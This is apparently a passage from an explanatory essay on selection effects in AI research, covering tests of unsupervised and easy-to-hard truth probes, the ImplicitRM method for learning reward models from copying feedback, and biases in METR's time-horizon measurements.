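In the second test, the share of correct solutions in the training set varied from 0% to 100%. Methods such as CCS are designed for an even mix of true and false claims, which nobody can guarantee without labels. Compared with a balanced set, CCS and PCA did much worse when every training solution was correct but, surprisingly, as well or better when every solution was wrong. The easy-to-hard probe was unaffected because it never used this training set. Most methods also did poorly at identifying malicious computer commands when nearly all the training examples were safe.

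The third test mixed mathematics claims with political opinions that have no objectively correct answer. A good method would give very high scores to correct solutions, very low scores to wrong ones and middling scores to opinions. Canavan and colleagues measured this with

$$
\text{relative confidence}=\frac{\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(G)+\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(P)+\tfrac14(\mu_G-\mu_P)^2},
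$$

where *G* and *P* are the scores for mathematics and politics and μ*_G* and μ*_P* are their averages. The result is 50% if the two sets of scores have the same distribution, and approaches 100% as the political scores gather around the average for mathematics.

No method without labels for the target task reached 60%. If the averages were equal, 60% would mean that the political scores still had two thirds the variance of the mathematics scores. Yet some methods had more than an 80% chance of scoring a correct mathematics solution above a wrong one, so a method could do well on answerable questions without recognising unanswerable ones. However, the mixture of mathematics and politics is artificial, and some methods mainly separated the two subjects.

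### Combining the two families

Unsupervised methods might find the concepts that organise the hard questions, and labels on easy questions might show which of those concepts is truth. Canavan and colleagues tried this in two ways. In one, they trained a single probe on a weighted sum of the CCS objective for the unlabelled hard questions and an ordinary supervised objective for the labelled easy ones.

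The other combined 128 or 256 probes, giving more weight to those that did better on the easy labels. Each weight was proportional to e^((*a* − 0.5)/0.1), where *a* is the probability that the probe ranks a true easy statement above a false one. A probe with *a* = 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of a probe that does no better than chance. Another ensemble used no labels and reversed any probe that disagreed with the others on more than half of the examples.

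These combinations sometimes helped. Among the methods that used no target labels, only ensembles of PCA probes followed factual accuracy more closely than political leaning. But no combination was reliably better across the tests, and none fixed overconfidence on unanswerable questions.

### Separating selective labels from misleading features

Most of these failures are not evidence about selective labelling. The unsupervised methods used no labels, so the choice of what to label cannot explain why they followed the professor. The easy-to-hard probe used selective labels, but they were all about the sizes of numbers. Its training questions were therefore both easier and on a different subject, and its results do not separate the two effects or show how a probe trained on easy word problems would do on hard ones.

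No professor appears in the number comparisons, so the professor creates the same ambiguity as the reporter that imitates human beliefs. The professor is wrong half the time, so a few labels on randomly chosen word problems would resolve the ambiguity.

The unbalanced training sets are closer to the missing-data problem, since whether a claim appears in them depends on whether it is true. But the examples are unlabelled, so these sets don't test the effect of people choosing which examples to label.

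The experimenters know the answer to every "hard" question in these experiments, since they could not score the models otherwise. Even a random sample of these questions would leave out those that nobody can answer. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to unsolved scientific questions. Canavan and colleagues warn that without known answers, a method could fail unnoticed until the consequences became serious.

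### Feedback from users who choose to give it

Reward models can be trained on selectively labelled data even when the questions are ordinary. A company might treat copying a reply as a sign that the user liked it, but many users like a reply without copying it. People may copy useful factual answers much more often than parts of a casual conversation.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, try to correct for this. Let *y* be the probability that a user likes a reply and *t* the probability that the user is disposed to copy a reply of this kind if they like it. The probability of a copy is *yt*, and the probability that the user liked a reply they didn't copy is

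$$
\frac{y(1-t)}{1-yt}.
$$

ImplicitRM estimates *y* and *t* together, then counts each uncopied reply as partly liked and partly disliked. The resulting training objective is provably unbiased if the estimated probabilities are correct.

Copying records do not determine the probabilities, however. Suppose that users copy 40% of replies of a certain kind. They might like 80% of the replies and copy half of the ones they like, or like 50% and copy 80% of the ones they like. An uncopied reply has a 67% chance of being liked in the first case but only 17% in the second. Swapping *y* and *t* leaves the likelihood of the copying data unchanged, so the method needs information beyond the records to distinguish the two cases. This is the same problem as with the hypothetical listener's two worlds.

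Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three data sets with explicit ratings and used simulated copying to hide most of the information during training. The table gives *R*², the share of variation in the true preferences that each reward model explained.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncopied replies count as disliked | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| IPS | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
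| Doubly robust | 0.103 | 0.231 | 0.501 |
| SelectMix, a method for noisy labels | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.735 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

The basic IPS and doubly robust methods sometimes did worse than ignoring the selection. As adapted here, they still treated every uncopied reply as disliked, and weighting does not correct wrong labels. ImplicitRM had the highest *R*² on all three data sets, but the researchers simulated the selection, and real users may choose what to copy for reasons the simulation does not include.

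### Measuring ability where answers are hard to check

Tests of AI systems also favour tasks with checkable answers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, rates models by how long the tasks they can complete take people. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the abilities needed for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

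The update added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such tasks need human judges, so they cost more to score than code that a computer can test.

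Checkable tasks are also easier to use for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautions that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are harder to check. How easily a task can be checked therefore affects both which abilities researchers measure and which improve fastest. An average over checkable tasks could overstate progress on other tasks, much as the ratings listeners volunteer overstate how much they like songs in general.

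METR's human completion times involve another kind of selection. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) points out that METR's original analysis averages only the successful human attempts. If people who would have needed longer tend to fail or give up, the average makes the tasks look too short and understates the length of task a model can complete. Accounting for failed attempts raised the estimated lengths by 28% to 47%, but changed their doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data from METR.
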